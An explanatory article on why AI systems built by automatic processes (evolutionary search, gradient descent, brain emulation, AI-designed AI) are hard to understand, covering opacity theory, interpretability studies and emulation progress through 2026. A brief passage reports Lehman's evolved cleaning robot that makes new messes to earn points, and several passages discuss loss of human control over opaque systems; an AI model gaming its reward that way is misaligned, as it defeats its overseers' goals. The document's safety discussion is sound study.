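# Why AI systems made by brain emulation, evolutionary search and other automatic processes are hard to understand

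## Getting a working system without designing how it works

Programmers who write software by hand decide how each part will do its job. Several ways of building artificial intelligence are *automatic processes*, procedures that produce a working system without a person making those decisions. A team can copy the wiring of a brain into a computer. It can let a program randomly vary candidate designs and keep those that score well, or adjust the numbers inside a neural network, often many millions of them, until the network's answers improve. More recently, people have also had AI systems write other AI systems. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have argued that systems made in these ways are harder to understand than ordinary programs, and therefore harder to trust where a failure could hurt someone.

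### Why hand-written software can usually be read

A programmer splits a large task into smaller ones, limits how the parts can affect each other, and then splits each part again until every piece is small enough for one person to hold in mind. Anyone who later wants to know how the program works can follow the same divisions, opening the part that matters and ignoring the rest. An explanation that divides a system into parts and gives the job of each is a *functional decomposition*. Producing one for hand-written software takes little extra work, because the programmers already needed one to write it.

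Some ways of dividing a program into modules make it much easier to understand than others. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two ways of dividing a small program that generates an index. The program rotates each line of a text so that every word takes a turn at the front, then lists all the rotated lines alphabetically. The first version had one module for each processing step. All the modules relied on the same details of how the lines were stored in memory, so changing the storage meant changing every module, and nobody could understand the output module without knowing something about the three before it. In the second version, each module hid one design decision from the others. Only the storage module depended on how the lines were stored, and the other modules accessed them through a few named functions. Parnas judged that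 a reader could understand this version one module at a time, though he called this judgment subjective.

He also noticed that the two versions might be identical once assembled into a running program. They differed in the other representations, which people keep for changing, documenting and understanding the software. So much of what makes a program readable is material the computer doesn't need in order to run it. An automatic process typically produces only the running version.

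Simon (1962) argued more generally, in *The architecture of complexity*, that many complex systems consist of subsystems nested inside larger subsystems. He called such systems "nearly decomposable" when the links that cut across the hierarchy matter little enough to neglect at first. He added that complex systems without such a hierarchy may largely "escape our observation and our understanding" (quoted in the blog post *Simon on complexity*, 2013). He also argued that evolution, like design, works far more efficiently with hierarchically organised subsystems. A system that nobody designed may or may not, therefore, have parts that can be studied separately. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of the essay, thought Simon a little optimistic, because the cross-cutting links are nonlinear and their effects are hard to predict in any general way.

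Programs written by people can also be hard to understand. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI, collects views on the subject. It includes a 1988 complaint that programmers often wrote problem-solving systems whose important properties belonged to the system as a whole, so nobody could investigate what any single piece contributed. The post also acknowledges that some systems that can be inspected in principle are so complex that they are effectively opaque.

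### Four processes that skip the design step

*Whole-brain emulation* would produce a computer model that behaves like a brain because it reproduces the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from *simulation*, in which a model matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing their internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would find the memory or report that there was none.

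*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describes one way a brain might be emulated. Technicians would preserve the brain, slice it thinly and scan the slices in enough detail to capture the neurons and the *connectome*, the map of connections between them. They would then combine the scan with neuroscientific theory about how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and run the result on a powerful computer. This requires a lot of knowledge about the components, but nobody has to know what a particular circuit contributes to remembering a face or losing one's temper.

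An *evolutionary algorithm* varies candidate designs at random, scores them and builds on those that score best. A person usually writes the *fitness function* that produces the score. A case small enough to run by hand is choosing, from six metal blocks weighing 3, 5, 8, 13, 21 and 34 grams, a set that weighs exactly 50 grams. A string of six bits describes a set, with 1 for a block on the scale and 0 for a block left off. The fitness function is the gap between the total and 50 grams, and smaller is better. The algorithm starts with a random string, such as 010010, which puts the 5-gram and 21-gram blocks on the scale. They weigh 26 grams, so the gap is 24. In each round, the algorithm makes three copies of the current string, flips one randomly chosen bit in each, and keeps the best string so far.

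| Round | Three altered copies (total in grams, gap) | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110010 (29, gap 21); 010110 (39, gap 11); 010000 (5, gap 45) | 010110 |
| 2 | 000110 (34, gap 16); 011110 (47, gap 3); 010111 (73, gap 23) | 011110 |
| 3 | 111110 (50, gap 0); 011100 (26, gap 24); 011010 (34, gap 16) | 111110 |

The flips here were lucky, and most runs would take longer or get stuck. But the search found an exact answer, which uses every block except the heaviest, and nobody decided that the heaviest should stay off. A run that began at 000001 could have reached 100101 instead, which uses the 3, 13 and 34-gram blocks and also totals 50. Whether the 21-gram block belongs on the scale depends on what else is there. The first answer needs it, but adding it to the second would bring the total to 71. With six blocks, it is easy to see why either answer works. The same loop also works on long programs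 and electronic circuits, including one well-known chip whose workings puzzled its makers, and in those cases somebody has to work out the explanation afterwards.

*Gradient descent* is the usual way to train a neural network, a large arrangement of simple units whose connections carry adjustable numbers. It repeatedly nudges those numbers in the direction that reduces the network's error. For example, a network might have a single adjustable number, w, by which it multiplies its input. If the input is 2, the right output is 10, and w starts at 3, then the output is 6 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to w is 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16, so raising w will lower the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope from w moves it to 3.8, which raises the output to 7.6 and lowers the squared error to 5.76. Further steps bring w ever closer to 5.

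Gradient descent calculates which way to change all the numbers in a network at once, whereas the block search had to guess which bit to flip. People choose the network's layout, the training examples and the measure of error, but they don't choose the numbers, which the trained network's behavior depends on. *Argument for AI x-risk from powerful black boxes* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) describes the AI systems of that year as the result of "repeatedly modifying random systems in the direction of desired behaviors".

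The idea that AI systems might build other AI systems is at least as old as a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) recounts Good's argument that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also design better machines. Unlike the other automatic processes, this one may well include a design step. An AI system can write a program in named, commented modules, as a programmer would, and a person may then be able to read it like any other code. It can also set up a training run or an evolutionary search, in which case the people in charge understand the result no better than if they had started the run themselves. Either way, the process counts as automatic if no person decided how the parts do the job.

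### Process and product

Understanding the *process* that makes a system is different from understanding the *product*, the system that comes out. The block search and the one-number version of gradient descent can each be explained completely in a few sentences, but someone who understands either explanation still doesn't know which solution a given run will find or why that solution works.

Full access to a system does not guarantee an understanding of how it works. MIRI points out that a brain emulation built with the neuroscience of 2013 would have been mostly a black box because so little was known about how the brain works, even though its owners could have searched every bit of it with database tools. MIRI expects this to improve, since neuroscience would probably advance a long way before anyone built an emulation, and a working emulation would speed up that progress.

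A system is *opaque* when its makers cannot explain how its parts produce its behaviour. Whether it is opaque depends on who is asking and what they want to know, and a system made by an automatic process is not always opaque. In the best-known example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose mortgage algorithm turns down black applicants, although the bank has withheld all information about race from it. They write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of an evolutionary search, it may be nearly impossible to find out why this happens, or even how. If it uses a decision tree (a branching series of simple tests) or a Bayesian network (a chart of which facts affect the probability of others), an auditor may discover that it has been using addresses in poor neighbourhoods.

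The bank's decision tree is also a product of machine learning. An algorithm fits it to data, without a programmer having to choose its tests. The example therefore contrasts two kinds of learned system, and the readable one was also produced automatically. But MIRI adds that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar human concept is not necessarily any clearer than a large neural network.

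### How opacity became a safety concern

The earliest warning that MIRI quotes, from Margaret Boden in 1977, was about programs in general. She compared AI researchers to the sorcerer's apprentice, who knew enough magic to start the brooms but not to stop them, and asked for intelligible, explicit programs so that humans could stay in control. By 1996, the safety problems of older systems, built on explicit search and hand-entered knowledge, seemed trivial to Blay Whitby compared with those of neural networks and genetic algorithms (a common type of evolutionary algorithm). He thought people could test these systems on many cases but would typically never know exactly how they worked.

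In Melanie Mitchell's 1998 account of genetic algorithms, the person running the search asks for high fitness but does not specify how to reach it. The evolved programs are often very long, with many irrelevant pieces attached to the core that does the computing. Mitchell had tried to find that core by hand, and she reports that doing so is usually a lot of work and "sometimes almost impossible".

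Sebastian Nusser wrote in 2009 that experts in safety-critical fields distrusted neural networks, even ones that were very accurate on the available data, because nobody could feasibly prove that they would perform well on every possible input. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A system that people can inspect allows further checks, such as *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. MIRI therefore recommended putting disproportionate effort into transparent methods and into tools for making opaque ones easier to understand.

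The evidence for this was thin. The post presents it as a common view, without claiming to know of a consensus. It relies mainly on practitioners' statements, plus one graph that ranks a handful of methods. It leaves open whether a logical system with 100,000 rules would be any easier to follow than a Bayesian network with 100,000 nodes. Hand-written software was also a weaker standard of comparison than the argument needed. In the CICS project, a frequently cited success for formal methods, engineers had applied them to only about a tenth of the system.

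Chalmers divided AI systems in a similar way when he asked whether people could control what an advanced system values. Someone who programs an AI directly might write its goals in, but someone who evolves or trains one can influence its final state only through the starting point, the algorithm and the behaviour that earns a reward. He found evolution especially worrying, because systems selected for their own reproduction are not very likely to defer to another species. He found brain emulation more reassuring, because an emulated person would probably keep the basic values of the original, with imperfections "that we understand well".

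Chalmers's claim is compatible with MIRI's description of the same technology as mostly a black box, though the two seem at odds. Chalmers was referring to our familiarity with human character, and MIRI to the mechanism inside the brain. Much of the later disagreement depends on which of these two things people mean by "understand".

Bostrom and Yudkowsky extended the concern to systems that rewrite themselves. They suspected that keeping a system's goals predictable through many rounds of self-improvement would be easier with methods based on probability theory than with evolutionary methods, but they called this claim controversial. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, put more weight on the fitness function. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each mess it clears up may evolve to make new messes, and people can see what went wrong without understanding the robot's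 controller. Grace and colleagues later argued more generally that people have mostly built technology by understanding the mechanisms involved, that AI developers no longer do, that systems nobody understands are more likely to have unwanted effects, and that in very powerful systems those effects could be catastrophic.

### The four processes in late 2026

The leading AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent. Nobody has emulated a human brain, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that doing so is a few decades away. Researchers who use evolutionary search now often have a language model propose the changes, whereas older programs flipped bits at random. AI systems also write a growing share of the code that engineers use to build new AI systems, mostly still under human direction.

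## What it means to understand a system, and to predict it

### Five meanings of "understand"

Someone who claims to understand an AI system may mean that they know how people made it, can inspect every part of it, can trace one run by hand, can break it down into parts by function, or can predict what it will do in new conditions. Programmers can usually claim all five for a small program they wrote themselves, so the five are easy to confuse. With other systems, a person can have any of the first four without the one listed after it.

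Many university students learn how to train neural networks and understand the procedure well, but they have no access to the networks that companies train in much the same way and keep on their own servers.

Someone who can inspect every part of a system may still be unable to trace a single run of it by hand. A network that recognises photographs might do ten million multiplications for one picture. Its owner can look up any of the numbers involved, but doing the multiplications on paper, at ten seconds each, would take more than three years without a break.

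A person can also trace every step of a calculation without knowing what the steps are for. This recipe gives the weekday of any date from March to December in the years 2000 to 2099. Add one to the number of the month, multiply by 13, divide by 5 and drop the fraction. Add the day of the month, the last two digits of the year, and a quarter of that two-digit number, again dropping the fraction. Divide the total by 7 and keep the remainder, where 0 means Saturday, 1 means Sunday and so on. For 7 October 2026, the four terms are 28, 7, 26 and 6, which add up to 67. Dividing 67 by 7 leaves 4, which means Wednesday.

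A ten-year-old could follow this, but few adults would guess what the 13 and the 5 are for. A functional decomposition explains what each part does. A 31-day month moves the weekday forward by three, and a 30-day month moves it forward by two. Multiplying by 13/5 and rounding down happens to produce those threes and twos in the right order. The year's digits add one day for each year, and the quarter adds the leap days.

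Even a good functional decomposition may not let us predict a system's behavior. A double pendulum is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Physicists know what each rod and pivot contributes, but they cannot predict where the lower end will be after a minute of vigorous swinging, because tiny differences in how the pendulum starts soon grow into very different motions.

Prediction without explanation is common too. Sailors foretold the tides for centuries before anyone could say what caused them.

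### Opaque to whom, and when

Much of the philosophical work on this subject starts from a definition in Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). Humphreys calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that matter for justifying the result. The process is *essentially* opaque to a person if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know them all. He thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce in practice.

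A payroll program, for example, may be opaque to the employees whose pay it calculates but clear to the programmer who maintains it, and it may become opaque to her too if she doesn't open it for ten years. Humphreys points out that new mathematics could remove opacity, for instance if someone found an exact solution to equations that scientists can now solve only by lengthy computation. In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that a person's limits do not account for every kind of opacity.

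In *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schliesser adds a time limit to this idea, restating it as an inability to survey the steps from input to useful output in time for the person who has to decide or who bears responsibility. By that standard, a control-room operator with thirty seconds and an accident investigator with a year could reasonably disagree about whether the same system is opaque.

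Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that the original definition is hard to apply because it doesn't make clear what counts as a relevant element. Suppose scientists run a climate simulation to estimate how far the sea will rise. If an element is the whole computed state of the climate at some date, there are few enough for the scientists to examine each one in the output, so the simulation is not opaque. If an element is a single addition that the computer performs, nobody could know all the elements, but it is doubtful that any particular addition is relevant.

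Durán and Formanek suggested in 2018 that a simulation is opaque when nobody can survey all the steps that justify its result, which Beisbart takes to mean that nobody can check them by hand. He agrees that simulations are opaque in this sense but thinks the definition is too narrow. He defines a method as opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

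People can check that a proof is correct without fully understanding it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude, the company's AI model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the proof runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets software check every logical step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day. But Alpöge admitted that he did not yet fully understand it, according to the same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*.

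No human will check 17 million lines by hand, so the proof is opaque in Durán and Formanek's sense. The software makes up for that almost entirely, although a person must still confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians still lack an explanation of why the hypothesis is true, and Beisbart's definition is the one that covers this. It is also the closest to what people usually mean when they complain that nobody understands an AI system.

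### Studying a designed chip as if nobody had designed it

Neuroscientists have no design documents for the brain, so they cannot easily tell whether their methods lead to the right explanation. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tried a range of popular neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understood, the MOS 6502 processor. The chip was used in the Apple I and, in an almost identical version, the Atari games console. Another team had photographed its silicon under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. That wiring diagram was good enough to simulate the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and Jonas and Kording treated the three games as if they were behaviours of an animal.

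They could see the state of every transistor and wire at every moment, a level of access that brain researchers don't have. They also knew what a good answer would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, it sends the contents of two registers, which are small data stores, through an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Electrical engineering students routinely learn this functional decomposition.

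Researchers often try to find out what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can no longer do when that part is damaged. Jonas and Kording damaged the chip one transistor at a time, forcing each to stay switched on, and checked whether the system still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Transistors with this effect |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
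| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be slightly off.) Someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude from the 186 that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors and *Space Invaders* transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors belong to adders and other general-purpose circuits, and an observer learns little about what they do by seeing which games fail without them.

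The other methods did little better. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest pixel, but the ones that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in *Pitfall*. Another analysis detected the chip's clock and the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. These signals are real and important, but nobody could have worked out the textbook account of the chip from them.

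The test put the methods at a disadvantage in some ways. The simulation covered only the start of three games, with nobody playing. Jonas and Kording think they would have learned much more from damaging transistors if they could have controlled exactly which code the chip ran, for example by making it repeat a single operation. Knowing in advance that processors contain adders would also have helped, because they could then have looked for them. They conclude that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, though not with the approaches they were using. They also warn against generalising from a chip to a brain, which evolved and is much more complicated.

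The experiment confirms that complete access to a system does not by itself provide a functional decomposition. But the chip had a functional decomposition, because a small team of people had designed it, so failing to find one in a trained or evolved AI system is weak evidence that none exists. The experiment is also evidence that the automatic process is not responsible for all of the difficulty. Someone who receives only the running version of a designed system may also find it opaque, as Parnas's two index programs suggest. The engineers' advantage came from the diagrams and concepts they had kept, which a system that nobody designed does not have.

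### Explaining the training code instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that, for now, people understand neural networks best through the procedure that trains them. They observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that people who work with such code understand it. After training, the makers can inspect every number in the network, but they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, or how a network that plays the board game Go chooses one move over another.

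Their main argument is about compression. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three short rules will never lose. No such short set of rules is known for Go. However many rules a Go player has learned, the ones they haven't learned still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Researchers had shrunk networks that classify photographs, but could not easily get them below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret than the originals.

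Lillicrap and Kording trace this to the world the networks learn about. Most adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that a famous song has red ones. None of these facts follows from a general principle, so a system has to store each one to know it. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that the same is true of brains, and would like neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

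They concede that somebody may find a language for describing trained networks compactly. They also propose a demanding test, which is that programmers should be able to use the language to write a powerful network without training one. Nobody has come close to doing that, although researchers have since worked out parts of what happens inside some trained language models.

The compression argument proves less than it seems to. A telephone directory hardly compresses, yet anybody can understand it, because it is an alphabetical list of names with numbers. A system can likewise store an enormous number of irregular facts and use a simple mechanism to look them up. We need experiments to find out whether trained networks are anything like this, because the size of the store does not settle it.

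The kind of understanding needed also depends on who needs it. Suppose a railway uses a trained network to read signals through a camera, and in fog the network classifies a red light as green. The safety engineer who investigates has the training code, and she may find from it that the measure of error was badly chosen, like the score of Lehman's cleaning robot. She can also add foggy pictures to the training set and retrain the network. Lillicrap and Kording have this kind of intervention in mind when they recommend knowing the learning procedure, and it may well be the best repair available.

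But the same code, started from different random numbers or run on different pictures, might have produced a network that read the signal correctly. Since both networks would share the code, it cannot explain why only one of them failed. Nor can she tell from the code whether the retrained network now misreads some other signal. The training pictures hold part of the answer, but Lillicrap and Kording point out that a person could go through all the images and labels without meaningfully grasping them as a whole. Knowing the process is very useful for building the next network but much less useful for judging whether this one works, so she has to look inside it or test it.

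### A short program that nobody can vouch for

Reading a program does not always reveal what it will do. The following lines take a positive whole number, n, and keep changing it until it reaches 1:

```
while n is not 1:
    if n is even, replace n with n / 2
    otherwise, replace n with 3n + 1
```

Starting from 10, the program produces 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then stops. It takes 10 steps to reach 1 from 26, but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. The mathematician Lothar Collatz conjectured in 1937 that every starting number eventually leads to 1. Every number anyone has tried does, according to Exame's *O 'meme' matemático que já consumiu gerações de pesquisadores* (2026), but nobody has proved that all numbers do.

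Mathematicians have made some progress. In 2019 Terence Tao published a result about "almost all" starting numbers, but, as Exame notes, it does not prove the conjecture. A September 2026 manuscript on ProofAtlas, a website where AI agents work on mathematics, claims that at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers reach 1 fairly quickly. Software had checked a formal version of the argument, but the site still listed the manuscript's review as open. AI systems had solved hundreds of other long-standing problems in the months before late November 2026, when *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026) still described this one as easy to state and hard to prove.

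Anyone can learn how a programmer would write these lines, see every part, trace a run and say what each line is for. The only thing missing is a proof that covers every starting number. Even so, the program is predictable for the numbers people have already tested, and for any other number almost everyone would expect it to reach 1.

In 1953, Henry Rice published a theorem that sets a more general limit. If a yes-or-no question is about what programs do, rather than how their code looks, and the answer is yes for some programs and no for others, then no single procedure can answer it correctly for every possible program.

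Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If one existed, somebody could write a program that ran the procedure on its own code and then did the opposite of what the procedure predicted. Suppose a company sold a checker that could determine whether any program will ever print the word DELETE. A customer could then find out whether a program will stop by removing all its printing instructions, making it print DELETE just before it stops, and running the checker on the altered program. That program prints DELETE if and only if the original stops. The checker would therefore do what Turing proved impossible, so no such checker can exist.

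Rice's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but it leaves open what people can prove about a particular program. For example, a program whose only instruction is "print 7" will clearly never print DELETE. Engineers can also avoid the problem by writing programs in forms that are easy to check, such as with loops that run a fixed number of times, or by accepting a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". The theorem also does not imply that the Collatz conjecture is unprovable.

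Turing's result also gives no reason to think that trained systems are less predictable than hand-written ones. A simple image-recognition network does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each picture and then stops, so Turing's problem doesn't arise. Its answers are hard to predict because of its size and the number of possible pictures. Hand-written programs often contain the kind of loops that led to Turing's result. A comparison of the two should therefore look at the guarantees engineers can actually obtain for each, without assuming that hand-written software is perfectly predictable.

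### Opaque systems that people can predict

Imagine a trained network that reads 16 on/off sensors in a lift and decides whether the doors may open. The lift company can try all 65,536 possible combinations of readings in a few seconds, record the answers and compare them with the safety rules. It will then know exactly how the network responds to any reading, even if nobody knows how the numbers inside produce those responses. This predicts only the network's behaviour, and a broken sensor could still cause an accident.

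Testing every possible input soon becomes impossible as the inputs grow. A standard exercise in machine learning is to recognise handwritten digits in pictures of 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be about 10<sup>236</sup> possible pictures. Lillicrap and Kording describe the networks that do this as somewhat trivial, yet report that even these can't readily be compressed into a form that people can read. Such a network may still be very reliable at sorting forms, provided that the digits on them look like the ones in its tests. If forms start to arrive from a country where people write their ones and sevens differently, the old test results may no longer show how reliable the network is.

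A chess player facing a much stronger program can be almost certain of losing, but cannot predict every move the program will make without a copy of it to consult. A player who could would be able to play those moves themselves, and would then be just as strong as the program. The result is much easier to predict than the moves because the program searches for moves that lead to winning positions and has a long record of finding them.

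This would be equally true of a program that programmers wrote line by line and could explain part by part. They would know why it tends to win, but they would still have to run it to find out what it will play next. A trained Go network may beat them just as reliably, although nobody can explain its play in the same way. In both cases, the forecast of a win depends on the program playing the game it was built or trained for, and a long record of wins would help little in guessing how well either program would do if somebody changed the rules.

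## Whole-brain emulation: copying a brain without explaining it

People can often predict each other without knowing how brains work. A woman who has shared an office with a colleague for ten years may know how he will take bad news, although neither of them could say what any group of his neurons contributes to his reaction. Similarly, we might be able to predict what a whole-brain emulation will do without knowing how it works. *Superintelligence 18*, a discussion post about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, lists as an open question whether the first working emulation will copy the low-level functions of a brain without much understanding of how people think. The answer depends on what the makers have to know at each step.

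### What the makers have to know

Researchers first record a living animal's neurons while it senses things and moves, either with electrodes or by making active neurons glow under a microscope. They need to recognize a *spike*, the brief electrical pulse by which most neurons signal, in the recording and identify which neuron produced it, but they don't need to know what the spike was for. The recordings later help set the model's adjustable numbers and provide data for checking the finished model.

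When Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed the field in 2025, nobody had recorded every spike from even 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Electrodes can time spikes to the millisecond, but only in a few thousand neurons at once. Microscopes cover far more neurons, but they usually take between 1 and 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes. Even in the tiny worm *C. elegans*, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the best recordings capture about half of the neurons while the worm is held still and less than a third while it crawls, because no software can follow its swinging head.

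To map the wiring, researchers photograph slices of the dead animal's brain, each tens of nanometres thick, through an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. These corrections took 33 person-years for the first complete map of an adult fly's brain, according to *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026). The people making them have to recognise the edge of a cell and the look of a *synapse*, the junction where one neuron affects another, but they don't need to know what a circuit does.

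Mapping has advanced faster than recording. The cost of reconstructing one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The table shows the state of both mapping and recording when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote.

| Animal | Neurons | Most recorded at once | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About half | Complete, for about ten worms |
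| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% of the brain | Whole brain photographed, corrections under way |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Tens of thousands | Complete for a female brain and a male nervous system |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About a million | One cubic millimetre |
| Human | About 86 billion | Tiny samples from patients | One cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked |

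The next step is to turn the map into a model that runs. The map shows how many synapses connect two neurons, but not how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it or how easily the receiving neuron fires. Electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine these properties.

These missing numbers matter even in a very simple model. A *leaky integrate-and-fire* model represents a neuron as a single number that rises with each incoming signal, leaks away between signals and triggers a spike when it reaches a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10, each signal adds 4, and a quarter of the total leaks away every millisecond. If signals arrive one millisecond apart, the number climbs to 4, 7, 9.25 and then 10.94, so the neuron fires on the fourth signal. If they arrive two milliseconds apart, the number stays below 9.2 however long the signals continue, so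 the neuron never fires. A small error in the leak or the threshold can therefore determine whether a neuron ever fires.

Recordings of activity help to set the numbers, but many different settings often fit the same recording. Imagine that neurons A and B both connect to neuron C. Throughout the recording, A and B fire together, and each time C's activity rises by 6. The strengths of the two connections could be 3 and 3, or 5 and 1, or 8 and −2, in which case B reduces C's activity. All three models match the recording perfectly. But if B fires alone, C's activity will rise by 3 in the first model, rise by 1 in the second and fall by 2 in the third. To find out which is right, researchers have to make B fire by itself, which they can do with light in animals whose neurons they have engineered to respond to it. Zanichelli and colleagues want many more experiments of this kind. They also note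 that very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same individual.

To learn, an emulation also needs the rules by which synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear over hours and days. These rules are particularly hard to measure because the methods that show a synapse in full detail destroy it, and so can show it only once.

Running the model is mostly a problem of computer engineering. Schons reports that in 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran 86 billion model neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of natural speed. The model was not a copy of anyone's brain. The researchers had estimated its wiring from an MRI scan of one team member's brain, which was far too coarse to show individual cells, and they gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, perhaps a fifth or a tenth of the real number.

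Finally, the makers connect the brain to a body, usually a simulated one. They have to decide which neurons a taste or a touch should excite, and how the activity of the outgoing neurons should move the limbs. To do this, they must know what at least some of the input and output neurons do, even if everything between them remains unexplained.

### Matching behaviour for the right reasons

Zanichelli and colleagues take their distinction between simulation and emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, since many different brains, and many things unlike brains, could have produced the same text. The language model trained on a diary therefore counts only as a simulation.

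In practice, it is harder to say what counts as an emulation, because an emulation reproduces a brain's internal causes only at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues assess a model on seven features, including the accuracy of its connections, the variety of its cell types, whether its connections can change, and whether it includes the chemicals that alter how brain circuits respond. They set a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation. A model that meets it may still be a poor emulation, because they judge faithfulness separately, by how well the model's predictions match the animal.

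Nobody knows which biological details a faithful copy needs. It may have to include hormones, brain cells other than neurons, or even how signalling molecules diffuse through the tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues think the only way to find out is to build models of small animals and see where they fail. The makers of an emulation may not need to know what a circuit is for, but they need to know which of its properties they can safely leave out, and that is already substantial knowledge about how brains work.

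### The virtual fly of March 2026

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly's brain made of leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. Mineault explains that they gave every neuron the same threshold, leak and delay. They set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, making the count negative if the connection was inhibitory, and multiplying it by a single number, which they found by trial and error and used for the whole brain.

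When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, activity spread through the wiring and reproduced the brain's feeding response. Schons says that this response matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and that the model also reproduced grooming. He adds that the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering. The model did not reproduce flying, learning or courtship song.

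Even so, the result is good evidence that a fly's wiring carries much of the information about what the fly does, because a model with only one number to adjust is unlikely to produce the right answer for the wrong reasons.

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of this brain model in a simulated body. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, then walks on and eats. Millions of people saw posts about the video, and Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

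According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the virtual fly's body has 87 joints and exchanges signals with the brain every 15 milliseconds. When a leg touches sugar, the program activates the brain's taste neurons. Virtual dust activates the neurons that sense touch on the antennae. To move the body, the program reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain. Two of these steer, one sets the forward speed and others start grooming. A separate motor neuron controls feeding.

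A controller trained to imitate real flies produces the walking. The brain model sends it signals to speed up or turn, and the controller converts them into leg movements. Eon Systems compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals, without simulating the engine. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each command neuron affects the movement.

Eon acknowledges other limits. The simulated fly has a working model of part of the visual system, but Eon calls the resulting activity somewhat "decorative" because it currently hardly affects what the fly does. The model also largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, all of which change how a living fly reacts to the same taste or smell. Eon cautions against taking the demonstration as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

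The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the ready-made body hides the brain model's mistakes. If the model sends a noisy or badly timed signal, the walking controller may still turn it into a tidy step, and viewers will credit the brain model. The surroundings may also have been so simple that the fly only ever had one sensible thing to do. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, would judge a model by whether its neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

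These criticisms don't undermine the 2024 result, because it didn't depend on a body. But they suggest that the video added much less to that result than most viewers thought.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Bing Wen Brunton, a biologist at the University of Washington, had already started work on a deliberately absurd virtual animal. She and her team published it about two weeks after Eon's announcement as a warning about how people interpret such models, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

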